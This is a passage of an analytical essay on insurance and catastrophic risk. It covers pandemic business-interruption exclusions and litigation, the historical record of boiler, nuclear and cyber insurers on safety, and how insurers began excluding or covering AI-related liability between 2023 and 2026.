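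Hartwig (2021), a finance professor who had previously run an insurance trade association, told a US Senate subcommittee in *Examining Frameworks to Address Future Pandemic Risk* that insurers usually pay only if physical loss of the property, or damage to it, caused the interruption. This condition prevents false claims and also keeps losses from being too correlated, because fires and storms damage a limited number of buildings at a time. A virus can empty every restaurant in a country without damaging any of them.

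Some policies have extensions that also pay when a public authority closes the premises or when someone catches a serious disease nearby. Insurers sold these extensions cheaply or as part of a package, with local problems such as food poisoning or vermin in mind.

### The exclusion of 2006

In 2003 SARS, a lung disease caused by a coronavirus, spread from southern China. Some Hong Kong businesses were insured against losses from a notifiable disease, one that doctors must report to the authorities, within 25 miles of their premises. None of them had a case on site, so they claimed under the 25-mile clause. They were still arguing over the clause in court nearly a decade later, according to Clyde & Co's *Hong Kong Insurance Update* (2012).

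American insurers changed their wording three years after SARS. On 6 July 2006 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard policies, filed a new exclusion with state regulators. The circular announcing it, *New Endorsements Filed to Address Exclusion of Loss Due to Virus* (Podoshen, 2006), gives 1 January 2007 as the proposed starting date. The exclusion removed cover for property loss, lost income and official closures caused by any virus, bacterium or other microorganism that can make people ill. Policies already excluded pollution, including contaminants, but courts sometimes read that exclusion narrowly. ISO worried about "the specter of pandemic" and claimants who would try to stretch the cover. A smaller drafting body filed its own version that November with avian flu in mind (Insurance Journal, 2006).

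ISO wrote that property policies "have not been a source of recovery" for losses of this kind. Lawyers for policyholders disagree. Two of them, quoted by Campbell (2025) in *Companion Case Briefs*, say that insurers paid millions of dollars for SARS interruptions and wrote the exclusion because of those payments. *History of Physical Loss* (2022) treats the payments as evidence that the industry thought a virus could cause physical loss. If the lawyers are right, an older policy without the exclusion covered a pandemic. Both accounts could be true if insurers paid the SARS claims under special clauses like the Hong Kong one rather than ISO's standard form.

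The exclusion came quickly partly because the standard wording changed for much of the market at once, so an insurer that adopted it had less reason to fear losing customers to a rival. Insurers could choose whether to use it, and some never did. Few customers seem to have objected.

### The pandemic policy of 2018

In May 2018 the broker Marsh began to offer PathogenRX, insurance that explicitly covered pandemics. The reinsurer Munich Re would pay the claims, and the epidemic modelling firm Metabiota supplied the data. Cover depended on triggers such as Metabiota's Pathogen Sentiment Index, and customers could choose which diseases, regions, expenses and months to cover, according to Insurance Journal's *New Marsh Coverage Protects Businesses From Pandemic Losses* (2018).

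Before COVID-19, no company bought the pandemic insurance offered by Marsh and Munich Re. Peter Lacovara of Marsh said that hotels, casinos and sports businesses had shown "modest" interest, in Insurance Journal's *This Insurance Would Have Helped in Coronavirus Crisis But Nobody Bought It* (2020). By April 2020 he was taking calls about it every day, but Munich Re had already excluded the new coronavirus. The broker Aon had created a similar product in December 2018 that paid hotels when their room revenue fell below its historical average. It is unclear whether any hotel bought it.

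Ignorance of pandemics can hardly be the whole reason companies went without pandemic cover. The World Economic Forum's annual global risks report had warned of a pandemic for years, as Marsh's chief executive, Doyle (2020), told Congress. The price may have been too high. Some companies may have assumed that their property policies already covered them. Lacovara said that risk managers had become "painfully aware" of the exclusion only once the pandemic arrived. Others may have expected the government to help, and it did.

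If the policy had sold well, Munich Re would soon have had to stop selling it. Lacovara said the company could sell only so much before the risk took up its whole balance sheet. The 2018 price for pandemic cover was therefore available only to the first few customers.

### Claims of $431 billion a month

In February 2020 ISO drafted two optional forms that gave limited cover for closures ordered because of the coronavirus. According to PropertyCasualty360 (2020), it supplied no loss costs, the estimates of expected claims that insurers use to set prices. Without them, an insurer that wanted to sell the cover would have had to guess what to charge.

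Once the closures began, the state regulators of the NAIC asked insurers what business interruption coverage they had sold. Nearly 83% of the policies excluded viruses or pandemics, and almost all required physical loss. According to FactSet's *Business Interruption Claims Likely as Lockdowns Return*, the NAIC counted more than 200,000 claims later in the pandemic, of which insurers had closed 82% without payment and paid about 3,000.

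Lawmakers in several states proposed making insurers pay anyway. The industry responded with estimates of the cost, which appear below with an estimate for business as a whole that Hartwig cited in 2021.

| Estimate | Businesses counted | Loss per month | Resources to set against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| APCIA, an insurers' trade association | 100 or fewer employees | $255 billion to $431 billion | About $800 billion of capital; commercial property premiums of $6 billion a month |
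| AM Best | Those the proposed laws would help, mostly small | $150 billion to $200 billion | $633 billion of exposed capital |
| Hartwig | All | Up to $1 trillion | Commercial property premiums of $4.5 billion a month |

APCIA's *American Property Casualty Insurance Association Releases New Business Interruption Analysis* estimates that the combined capital of all American home, car and business insurers would last two to three months if it were used to pay pandemic business interruption losses. AM Best's *Two Months of Retroactive Business Interruption Coverage* reached a similar conclusion through a separate calculation.

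A Reuters report in Carrier Management described how the industry used APCIA's figure to defeat the proposed laws. The figure was a worst case, based on the assumptions that every small firm with interruption cover could claim and that 60% to 90% of small firms were affected. Campbell argues that it was wildly inflated, because only 40% of businesses had the cover and 83% of policies excluded viruses, so the true cost "would be in the millions per month". But those percentages leave 6.8% of businesses with cover and no virus exclusion, and 6.8% of APCIA's range is $17 billion to $29 billion a month. If APCIA had already left out firms without the cover, only the virus exclusions reduce its range, to $43 billion to $73 billion. Insurers could have survived that for a few months, though it would have been among their most expensive disasters ever.

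APCIA was right not to apply the discount for exclusions when it estimated what the proposed laws would cost, because those laws would have overridden the exclusions.

### What American courts made of "physical loss"

Businesses sued instead, and by February 2022 they had filed more than 2,200 cases. The University of Pennsylvania's law school kept count. On 15 October 2020 the Covid Coverage Litigation Tracker's *Updated motion to dismiss and virus exclusion box score* (2020) listed 31 early rulings:

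| | Insurer won | Policyholder won |
|---|---|---|
| Policy had a virus exclusion | 16 | 3 |
| Policy had none | 4 | 8 |

A policyholder "won" at this stage if the judge let the case continue, so a win did not settle the merits. Even so, the outcome of most cases seemed to depend on the exclusion.

Appeal courts then made the exclusion matter much less. They held that "physical loss or damage" requires some change to the property, and a virus that can be cleaned away causes none. By June 2022 every regional federal appeals court had reached essentially that conclusion, according to Insurance Journal (2022). In a case about a dental practice, the Pennsylvania Supreme Court added that the insurer owed lost income only until the owner had repaired or replaced the property, a limit that makes little sense if nothing needs repair.

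North Carolina's highest court decided two cases on 13 December 2024 that come closest to a controlled test of the virus exclusion. The policies were nearly identical, but the one Zurich sold to Cato, a clothing chain with more than 1,300 shops, excluded contamination by viruses, while those Cincinnati Insurance sold to sixteen restaurants and bars did not. In both cases the court accepted that losing the use of a building could be a physical loss, because "loss" must mean something different from "damage" and an ambiguous term counts against the insurer that wrote it. It also noted that more than 80% of such policies excluded viruses, unlike Cincinnati's. The court ruled for the restaurants and against Cato, whose policy had the exclusion.

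Campbell, using the tracker's figures, counts only Vermont's high court as agreeing with North Carolina's. Twelve state high courts had ruled the other way and seven had sent cases back without deciding the question. Robinson Cole expects little further cost, because most North Carolina policies give customers only two or three years to sue (*COVID-19 Business Interruption Cases Reach the End of the Road*, 2025). The only policyholder to win before a jury, a Texas hospital, lost on appeal, according to Farella Braun + Martel's *Judges Wipe Out Business Interruption Policyholders' First (And Only) COVID Win* (2026).

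So most American insurers that had never adopted the 2006 exclusion avoided liability too. In hindsight, the exclusion mainly saved the insurers that had it from arguing over coverage. Nobody could have known that in 2006, and in October 2020, when policyholders were ahead eight to four in court, insurers without the exclusion had reason to worry. Campbell suspects that warnings of ruin for insurers also swayed judges, though that would be hard to prove.

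### The British clauses

Most British small-business policies also pay for lost income only after property damage. But some had clauses covering disease or closure by a public authority, and in 2020 many insurers refused to pay on them. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how insurers treat customers, brought a test case against eight insurers over 21 sample wordings. The result could affect 370,000 policyholders, who held 700 types of policy from 60 insurers.

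The insurers' best argument was that local cases of disease had not caused the closures. A clause might cover disease within 25 miles of a pub, but the government closed every pub in the country, so that pub would have closed even if nobody within 25 miles had been ill. On that reasoning, the clause would become less useful the further a disease spread.

The UK Supreme Court rejected this argument on 15 January 2021 in *Financial Conduct Authority v Arch Insurance (UK) Ltd and others*. It held that all the COVID-19 cases in the country were equally effective causes of the closures, so one case inside the radius was enough. The judges compared this to twenty people pushing a bus over a cliff when fourteen could have done it. It would be absurd to conclude that nobody pushed the bus over because no single push was necessary.

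The court also refused to reduce payouts on the grounds that the pandemic would have cost the business money anyway. This was worth a great deal to policyholders. Research that Hartwig cites found that American consumers' visits to businesses fell by 60%, mostly because people chose to stay away and only in small part because of legal restrictions. The insurers had relied on *Orient Express*, a 2010 ruling about a hotel, but the court said it was wrongly decided, so claims after storms and floods that devastate a whole area will also be easier to win.

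By 6 March 2023 insurers had agreed and paid 36,904 claims in full, for £1.41 billion, and had made interim payments of £295 million on another 1,074, according to the FCA's *Business interruption insurance test case* (2023). These were the regulator's last scheduled figures, and they exclude the largest commercial policies. The average settlement was about £38,000 and the average interim payment about £275,000, so the claims still open were mostly large.

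During the closures the government paid much of the wages of staff who were sent home, and insurers subtracted this from what they owed. In April 2026 the UK Supreme Court allowed the deduction in *Bath Racecourse Company Ltd and others v Liberty Mutual Insurance Europe SE* (2026). *Supreme Court Judgment in Business Interruption Insurance Appeal* (2026), by the barristers' chambers 3VB, puts the total deducted at about £1 billion. That total may include policies outside the FCA's count, but it means that public money paid for a large part of the loss even where the policy covered the closure.

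Businesses and governments generally bore the loss where insurers had corrected their wording, and insurers bore some of it elsewhere. American policies without an exclusion were an exception, because their requirement of physical loss usually barred claims anyway. British insurers lost on clauses that did not require physical loss. Litigation in Hong Kong over a 25-mile clause, which had begun years before, had given them a warning.

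### Four dates in two countries

1. First credible warning: 2003, when SARS interrupted businesses that had suffered no damage. Insurers knew about the influenza pandemic of 1918, but SARS showed how a disease could reach this kind of policy.
2. First large loss: 2020.
3. First change in price or terms: 2006 in the United States. The British wordings in the test case were still in force in 2020.
4. First run of years in which premiums covered losses: impossible to measure, because insurers did not charge separately for pandemics.

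American insurers corrected their policy wording three years after the warning and 14 years before the loss. The only others to act so far ahead were nuclear insurers, with the exclusions of 1958.

### Protecting the insurer without reducing the risk

Suppose 10,000 restaurants each have a 1 in 50 chance a year of a fire that costs $100,000. Each restaurant's expected loss is $2,000 a year. An insurer that covers them all expects 200 fires a year and will rarely see more than 250, so it needs about $5 million beyond the premiums to be safe. If investors want an extra 8% a year for putting that money at risk, that adds $40 to each restaurant's premium.

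Now suppose the 1 in 50 chance is of a pandemic that costs every restaurant $100,000 in the same year. The expected loss is still $2,000 each, but the insurer collects $20 million a year and would owe $1 billion when the pandemic came. To be sure of paying, it needs nearly all of that from the start. At 8%, the capital costs about $80 million a year, or $8,000 per restaurant. This brings the price to $10,000 before expenses, five times the expected loss. Most restaurants would refuse to pay that, and an insurer that charged only $2,000 would not have enough money to cover the claims.

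A reinsurer can sometimes use the same capital to back several risks, because a Florida hurricane and a Japanese earthquake seldom happen in the same year. Hartwig points out that this fails for pandemics, which also damage financial markets and other lines of insurance, so the insurer's capital shrinks when it is needed.

An insurer that excludes pandemic losses corrects its own mispricing, because its premium then matches what it has promised to pay. The restaurants' expected loss stays the same. After the 2006 exclusion, owners bore that risk without enough savings to cover it, and many did not know they were uninsured for it. No one had collected premiums for the risk, and when the pandemic came, Congress approved more than $5.7 trillion of relief within a year and borrowed nearly all of it.

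Leaving the loss with restaurants does not reduce the danger either, because a restaurant can save cash but cannot make a pandemic less likely. Governments might do so by tracking diseases or preparing vaccines, but they do not pay premiums to property insurers. When insurers excluded reactor accidents in 1958, their pools and a federal backstop already covered the danger elsewhere, but in 2006 no one set up either for pandemics.

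### Tighter exclusions and unbuilt backstops

Since 2020 insurers have widened the exclusion, and within a year of the first closures new policies defined terms such as "communicable disease" and "microorganism". Campbell thinks virus exclusions are now probably universal. He also cites policyholders' lawyers who complain that insurers use the COVID-19 rulings on physical loss to resist claims unrelated to a pandemic. Marsh was still selling PathogenRX in 2021, according to its fact sheet *PathogenRX* (2021).

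NCOIL (2020), a council of state legislators, discussed three American proposals for the government to bear some or all future pandemic losses: the Pandemic Risk Insurance Act, the Business Continuity Protection Program and a plan from the insurer Chubb. The Pandemic Risk Insurance Act followed the terrorism scheme that Congress created after the 2001 attacks, in which insurers sell the cover and the government pays most of a very large loss. Marsh's *Building Pandemic Resilience* argued for a similar partnership. Insurers' trade associations preferred the Business Continuity Protection Program, under which the government would carry the whole risk.

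State regulators backed a federal scheme in October 2020, according to *NAIC Supports Federal Backstop for Pandemic Business Interruption Risk* (2020), but its design was still in dispute that December. Marsh's parent company called for a federal scheme again in July 2021, in testimony to a Senate subcommittee (South, 2021). Congress has enacted none of these proposals.

The relief of 2020 and 2021 probably weakened the case for a pandemic backstop, under which businesses would pay in advance for help they had already received for free. Congress set up the nuclear backstop because utilities would not build reactors without one, whereas restaurants reopened without pandemic cover.

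## Whether insurance has made technologies safer, from steam boilers to cyber security

The virus exclusion of 2006 brought American insurers' premiums into line with the losses they covered, but it did not make pandemics less likely. Insurance reduces a danger only if it changes how people behave. Insured customers have less reason to prevent losses, an effect economists call moral hazard. To make a technology safer, insurers therefore have to prevent more harm than their cover encourages.

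### What insurers can do about a danger

*Regulation by Liability Insurance* (Baker and Swedloff, 2012) sorts insurers' methods into seven kinds, from pricing by risk to dealing with public regulators. Pricing by risk is the most familiar. The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue made a well-known case for insurers as regulators in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), and condensed it for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. They give the example of car insurers' discounts, often 20%, for a transmitter that helps to recover a stolen car. The device also deters thieves from stealing other people's cars, which benefits an insurer that covers the whole street but not the owner who installs it.

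An insurer can also refuse cover, or sell it only on conditions. In the early 1960s, pilots of the new corporate jets practised emergencies in the air, and some died doing so. Many chief pilots saw no need for flight simulators. Insurers as a group then told the jets' operators to use simulators or face very high premiums or no cover at all, according to an aviation executive quoted by Rosenkrans. Forty years later, a company that flew jets without simulator training was practically uninsurable.

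Airlines, by contrast, can seldom find out how much a safety measure will save them in premiums. Many insurers share each airline's policy and each sets prices in its own way, so an underwriter at Global Aerospace thought the saving was difficult or impossible to calculate in advance. Premiums do fall after an airline's claims improve. But in any five-year period about 90% of airlines have no major loss, so most of them learn very little from their own record.

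Insurers also pay for research and lobby for standards. The American car insurers' institute has crash-tested cars for decades and pressed for compulsory airbags.

### Seventeen shillings for inspection and three for insurance

A boiler is a closed metal vessel in which fire turns water into steam under pressure. It can burst if corrosion thins its plates or if a worker puts bricks on the safety valve to raise the pressure. Recorded explosions in Britain killed 209 people in the 1840s and 710 in the 1860s, according to Bartrip's *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain*.

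In 1855 the engineer William Fairbairn and other Manchester steam users formed an association to inspect members' boilers, partly to keep government inspectors away. It refused to insure the boilers because it thought insurance would make owners careless. In 1859 its chief engineer left to found a company that both inspected and insured boilers. By 1865 the company covered more than 10,000 boilers, while the association had fewer than 2,000, according to Fressoz, in *The Political Economy of Safety Standards*. By then the association had given in and was guaranteeing the boilers it inspected. The company charged 17 shillings a year to inspect a boiler and 3 to insure it.

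The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company brought the combination of boiler insurance and inspection to the United States in 1866. Its founders reasoned that insurance would give owners a reason to accept inspections and would guarantee the quality of those inspections, according to the company's history at Munich Re. At first Hartford also charged more for higher pressure. Fitch's *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting*, presented to American actuaries around 1916, gives the premium for a plant with two boilers and $4,000 of cover as $40 a year at 80 pounds of pressure and up to $60 at higher pressures. By the early 1880s pressure hardly affected the price. Inspection lasted longer, and when Fitch wrote it took about half of all premium income.

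Boiler inspectors found 1,685,920 defects from 1906 to 1915 and judged just over a tenth of them dangerous. In 1915 alone they found 1,489 overloaded safety valves and 3,371 fractured plates and heads. Fitch said that inspection lowered the loss ratio, and that insurers who spent less on it risked a rise in claims much larger than the savings. Inspectors could not detect every danger. According to an article reprinted by Farm Collector, a well-made, well-kept boiler running at its usual pressure exploded within five minutes of a Hartford inspector's arrival and killed him.

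### Separating the inspectors from the better boilers

In the 1860s about 6 in every 10,000 British boilers exploded each year, compared with about 2 in every 10,000 of those that insurers inspected. These rates are estimates because nobody took a census of British boilers. The gap overstates the effect of inspection if careful owners were more likely to buy it, or if insurers turned away the worst boilers.

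Fressoz also gives figures for four countries from 1882 to 1892. The table shows yearly rates per 10,000 boilers and the average number of deaths per explosion.

| Country | Explosions | Deaths | Deaths per explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 2.2 | 1.4 | 0.64 |
| France | 4.8 | 4.7 | 0.98 |
| United Kingdom | 4.9 | 2.4 | 0.49 |
| United States | 20 | 29 | 1.45 |

Safety codes cannot explain much of the British improvement, which began in the 1870s, because Parliament did not regulate industrial boilers until 1902. Better metal and design are harder to rule out. Bartrip's death counts and Fressoz's estimate of the number of boilers give a death rate of about 8 per 10,000 boilers a year in the 1860s, and the later rate of 2.4 is about 70% lower. But insurers covered only half of British boilers in the 1880s. If insured and uninsured boilers were equally deadly to begin with, inspections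 that prevented every death from insured boilers would have cut the death rate by only half. Uninsured boilers must have become safer too, perhaps because their owners bought better ones or copied the inspectors' advice.

France is a further reason for caution. Its explosion rate in the 1860s was also about 6, and it fell as far as Britain's did. French government engineers had checked each boiler once a year, from the outside only, and stopped after 1865, while British insurers made five visits a year, including one internal inspection. The comparison is imperfect because French boiler owners began to form inspection associations on the Manchester model in 1865. British boilers also killed half as many people as French ones. Until the 1880s British officials investigated only fatal explosions, through coroners' inquests, so the later British count may include many small explosions that the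 earlier one missed.

Hartford did not do as well. It recorded 170 American explosions in 1880, with 259 deaths, according to Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere*. *Steam*, a handbook on boilers, gives 198 explosions for 1887 and a similar average over ten years. American industry was growing fast, so the rate per boiler may have been falling. But two decades after Hartford's founding, American boilers were exploding four times as often as British ones, and Fressoz concludes that the company failed to attract customers and reduce the risk as the British insurers had.

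Some of the boilers most likely to explode also seem to have been the most expensive to inspect, because of where they were. Woodworking mills had 47 of the 170 explosions in 1880, more than any other kind of business. Fitch thought this was partly because sawmills maintained their boilers poorly. He also noted that inspectors travelling in the South and West got less done than those in the crowded North, which raised the cost per boiler.

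American locomotives and steamboats became safer with little help from insurers. Locomotive boilers were mostly uninsured, and Fitch reported noticeably fewer explosions after a federal commission took control of their design, construction and inspection. Congress passed a steamboat law in 1852, before Hartford existed, and explosions fell sharply at first. But *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* finds that steamboats had been getting steadily safer per person-mile from the beginning, and that federal research on boilers may have helped more than the rules did.

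The boiler insurers probably reduced explosions among their customers, though by less than the gap between 6 and 2 suggests. They may also have delayed protection for everyone else. In July 1869, when a bill for compulsory inspection was before Parliament, board members of one boiler insurer went to London to lobby against it. The bill's sponsors withdrew it in August without a debate.

### Inspecting nuclear plants

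American Nuclear Insurers, like the utilities' mutual NEIL, has nuclear engineers on its staff. Its engineers inspect the plants regularly, and the results determine an Engineering Rating Factor that raises or lowers each premium. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, treats this as a model of what a specialised insurer can do. (Trout works for a company that insures AI, and wrote the article partly to propose a similar insurer for AI developers.)

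These inspections show effort, but accident records can hardly show whether they work. Suppose that a reactor would melt down once in 2,000 years of operation without the insurers' inspections, and half as often with them. The chance of 95 reactors having at most one meltdown in 40 years would be 43% without the inspections and 75% with them. The American record so far, one partial meltdown, would be unremarkable either way. There is also no uninsured group of reactors for comparison, as there was for boilers. Smaller failures, such as unplanned shutdowns, are common enough to count, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspects the same plants, so any fall could not be attributed to the insurers alone.

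Premiums probably give nuclear operators only a weak incentive to improve safety. A 20% discount on the average liability premium for a single reactor would save about $220,000 a year. A utility's shareholders stand to lose far more in a meltdown, as General Public Utilities' shareholders did in 1979. The insurers' engineers are more likely to improve safety by noticing faults than by setting premiums.

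### Passwords, lawyers and ransoms

Many cyber insurers now refuse to cover companies that do not use multi-factor authentication, which requires a password and a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* (Riedenstein, 2025) credits insurers with making multi-factor authentication an industry standard, but gives no figures for breaches.

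Insurers' claims data come closer to measuring whether cyber insurance improves security. Eling and colleagues found that claims per stand-alone cyber policy in the United States fell by about a quarter between 2020 and 2022, as insurers tightened their requirements. The war in Ukraine could also explain the fall, as could insurers turning away applicants with the weakest security. Even if insured companies did become harder to break into, attackers could have moved on to others, whereas inspecting one boiler does not make another more likely to explode. A convincing study would therefore have to compare the number of breaches at similar companies with and without the requirements.

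Insurers can also increase risk. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), cited by Trout, find that cyber insurers hire lawyers who bury damaging information, which lowers the customer's liability but raises the risk of further harm. Insurance against ransomware may also attract criminals, since an insured victim can afford to pay. Kidnap insurers face the same problem, and Trout cites scholars who think these insurers have controlled it largely because a few firms dominate the market.

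### Ben-Shahar and Logue against Abraham and Schwarcz

Ben-Shahar and Logue argue that insurers often regulate safety better than governments do. Insurers collect detailed information about accidents and lose money if they misread it. After selling a policy, they gain from every loss the customer avoids. They can also win customers by finding a cheap precaution, requiring it and cutting the premium by more than the precaution costs. A government usually has to require a safety device of everyone or no one, while an insurer can charge more to customers who go without it.

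Their strongest example is probably insurance for injuries at work, which American employers have to buy. Insurers adjust each employer's premium to its past claims, and Ben-Shahar and Logue cite direct evidence that this improved safety, especially at larger firms. According to a 2012 review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, some of the article's other claims still awaited empirical testing.

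In *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022), Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz reply that insurance should be compared with no insurance. An employer that paid for all injuries itself would already have a reason to prevent them. Insurance weakens that reason, and a premium based on past claims restores only part of it, so they see such premiums as damage control rather than regulation. They apply the same logic to deductibles, which they regard as the uninsured part of a loss.

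This is a good objection to most lists of insurers' requirements, but it assumes that an uninsured employer would have paid for the harm it caused. A firm that would go bankrupt after a disaster, or that never expects to be sued, has little reason to be careful until an insurer charges it for the risk. Trout makes a similar argument and adds the cases of overconfident managers and firms that expect a government rescue. The evidence on British boilers also comes closer to passing Abraham and Schwarcz's test than the evidence on workplace insurance, because it compares insured boilers with uninsured ones.

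Abraham and Schwarcz also doubt that competing insurers have enough to gain from making their customers safer. Suppose an insurer spends $100,000 teaching a customer to reduce its expected losses from $500,000 a year to $400,000. If the customer renews for five years at the same premium, the insurer gains $400,000 after subtracting what it spent. If a rival notices the improvement and offers a lower premium after one year, the insurer only breaks even and has no financial reason to do the same again.

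Liability insurance gives the sceptics their best examples, because an insurer can reduce claims without reducing harm. Research that Trout summarises found that insurers covering company directors against shareholders' lawsuits often did little to limit misconduct. Insurers covering employers against discrimination claims focused more on avoiding lawsuits than on making workplaces fairer. Trout accepts these findings but attributes them to the kind of law involved. Where liability depends on proving fault, an insurer may find it cheaper to hide or contest the fault than to correct it. Strict liability, under which the injurer pays regardless of fault, gives the insurer less to contest.

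### Where the insurer's effort paid off

Corrosion and cracks in a boiler grow slowly, so inspectors could find them before they caused a loss and say what to repair. Asbestos insurers would have needed X-rays of other companies' workers to see the danger. A cyber insurer can check for multi-factor authentication, but the danger changes as criminals look for ways around it.

Boiler inspection also suited a yearly policy. Its benefit wore off as the metal aged, so a rival that won the customer had to start inspecting too and did not profit from the first insurer's spending. Multi-factor authentication stays in place when a customer changes insurers, so a rival can benefit from the first insurer's efforts to promote it. American Nuclear Insurers has no rival for its compulsory cover, so it keeps the benefit of whatever it teaches. Trout cites a Swiss study of housing insurance as evidence that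 monopoly insurers spend more on preventing losses. Under fault-based law, though, courts usually judge a company by its industry's normal practice, so an insurer that covers the whole industry may prefer that practice to stay undemanding.

The size of the possible loss also matters. Some British owners insured their boilers for a nominal sum, perhaps £100, to get a cheap inspection, and insurers with so little at stake sometimes did not inspect at all. Trout finds a similar pattern in research on pollution, where insurance seems to have reduced rare, very expensive accidents such as storage tank leaks, but did little to reduce frequent, minor pollution or made it worse.

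Studies have found that car insurance can make driving either safer or less safe. Cohen and Dehejia (2004) found strong evidence that it makes drivers less careful. Jin and Vasserman (2021) studied American drivers who let their insurer monitor them in exchange for a possible discount. Safer drivers were more likely to accept, and those who accepted then became 30% safer. The study separates the effect of signing up from differences in who signs up, which is not possible with the old boiler statistics.

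Insurers' safety conditions don't help if customers can buy the same cover from a less demanding insurer, as many companies could with cyber insurance in the years before ransomware. Corporate jet operators couldn't avoid simulator training this way because their insurers jointly required it. But insurers who can agree on safety conditions can also agree on terms that customers don't want, and nineteen American states sued over an alleged agreement of that kind after the liability crisis of the 1980s.

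## AI insurance from 2023 to December 2026: exclusions ahead of prices

Insurers have not yet inspected AI systems as closely as Hartford inspected boilers. Most are still deciding whether to cover AI. As chatbots spread in 2023, companies began to use AI to answer customers, screen job applicants, write software and design products. Their existing insurance usually covered the resulting losses because it did not mention AI. By December 2026 many American insurers had permission from state regulators to exclude AI, and a few were selling policies that explicitly covered it, at prices based on very few claims.

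Most of the new wording concerns generative AI, which produces content such as text, images or code. Insurers have also begun to worry about AI agents, which use the same technology to take actions, such as placing orders or changing a database, with little human supervision.

### Covered because nobody had excluded it

A business usually spreads its liability cover over several policies. Besides general liability and cyber insurance, it may buy professional liability insurance, also called errors and omissions, which pays claims over bad advice or faulty services. Technology companies buy their own version. Directors' and officers' insurance pays when shareholders or regulators pursue a company's managers.

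AI can cause a claim under any of these policies. A chatbot might defame someone, or an accountant might pass on a figure that a chatbot invented. Directors might exaggerate what their company's AI can do. An AI agent might leak customer records. According to the law firm Fenwick, insurers mostly handled such losses through cyber and technology policies that did not mention AI.

Silent coverage can still be priced correctly. If an AI system makes the same mistakes as the employee it replaced, equally often, the old premium is still about right. The price is wrong if the system fails more often or repeats one mistake thousands of times. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, gives the example of a badly calibrated camera system on a production line, which could pass a whole run of defective goods before anyone noticed, leading to thousands of identical claims.

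*The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington research institute CSIS, quotes a February 2026 finding by the reinsurance broker Lockton Re that general liability insurers did not model, underwrite or price AI risks.

### How much is still silent

Nobody seems to have counted the policies that are still silent. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) gives the most quoted figure, which is a share of risk rather than of policies. It reports that as of March 2026 more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was silent. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells cover that names AI, so he has a commercial interest in the figure, though his many co-authors include employees of insurers, brokers, Anthropic and OpenAI.

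A think-tank study found in September that most insurers were silent on AI (Rosanes, 2026, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*). In a Gallagher survey, one in five insurance professionals said that their policyholders had already had losses linked to AI (Regulation Tomorrow, 2026, *Silent AI risks finally make some noise*).

Underwriters often do not know which customers use AI. When the Lloyd's Market Association surveyed 144 people in its market in mid-2025, most answers rested on opinion, because insurers collected little information about AI when they sold a policy. Nearly half of the underwriters thought their customers managed AI risk adequately. In a survey by the consultancy Deloitte, only one business in five had a mature system for governing autonomous agents. The two surveys asked different people different questions, so the gap between their results is only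 suggestive.

Brokers disagree about how to read policies that don't mention AI. Some think that a technology policy's definition of "technology products and services" already includes AI. Others want explicit AI wording in cyber policies but not in technology policies. Jennifer Wilson of the broker WTW calls that a mistake in Insurance Business' *The cyber market is still working out AI coverage*.

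### From one insurer's clause to a standard form

The American insurer W.R. Berkley wrote one of the earliest and broadest exclusions. It has a form called "Artificial Intelligence Exclusion (Absolute)", whose number ends in 06-24, apparently for June 2024. McGinnis Lochridge's *The Silent Line* (2026), a law firm's newsletter, describes what it removes from directors', employment and fiduciary policies:

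- claims over content that AI generated, or over the company's AI products
- claims that the company had inadequate rules or training for using AI
- claims over what the company told the public about its AI plans and risks
- claims over anything a chatbot told a customer
- demands from regulators to investigate AI risks

The form's definition of AI is wide enough to include ordinary automated decision systems.

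In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that Berkley, AIG and Great American had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI risks from coverage. AIG told Illinois regulators that claims would probably increase, according to The Decoder. AIG also said it had no current plans to use the exclusion, so it was seeking permission for possible later use.

The Insurance Services Office (ISO), which belongs to the data company Verisk and drafted the standard virus exclusion in 2006, then published standard AI exclusions for the whole market to use. The three optional forms took effect in January 2026, and Verisk described them in Jergler (2026), *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*.

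| Form | Part of the policy | Harm it excludes if it arises out of generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Products and completed work | Bodily injury and property damage |

Personal and advertising injury includes defamation. An insurer that used only CG 40 48 would still pay if a ladder the policyholder designed with AI collapsed, but not if the policyholder's chatbot libelled a competitor.

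On 23 April 2026 The Information reported that state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI from corporate policies. Florida, Connecticut and Maryland had approved the most, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. CSIS counts more than 60 property and casualty insurers that filed for exclusions in 2026. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, August 2026) reported 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions in force and no replacement product from insurers with state-regulated policy forms.

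These figures are better evidence of how many insurers may exclude AI than of how many do. Alana McMullin, a lawyer quoted by Jergler, expected the filings to lead to wide use of the exclusions soon, but said that nobody would know until policies came up for renewal. Insurers also have reason to hesitate in a soft market, where they may lose customers by adding an exclusion. By November, Lucas (2026) reported in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* that exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies. Hinton (2026) reported in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* that Erin Kenneally, whose company sells underwriters evidence for pricing AI, said insurers were excluding AI from policies faster than they were adding coverage for it.

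ISO confirmed in July 2026 that it was also drafting exclusions for AI agents.

### When does a loss arise out of AI?

ISO defines generative AI as a machine-based learning system, trained on data, that can create content or "responses". Lyons's camera system learns from data, but it only marks each item pass or fail. The exclusion applies to the defective goods if that result counts as a response, but the insurer has to pay if the definition covers only systems like chatbots.

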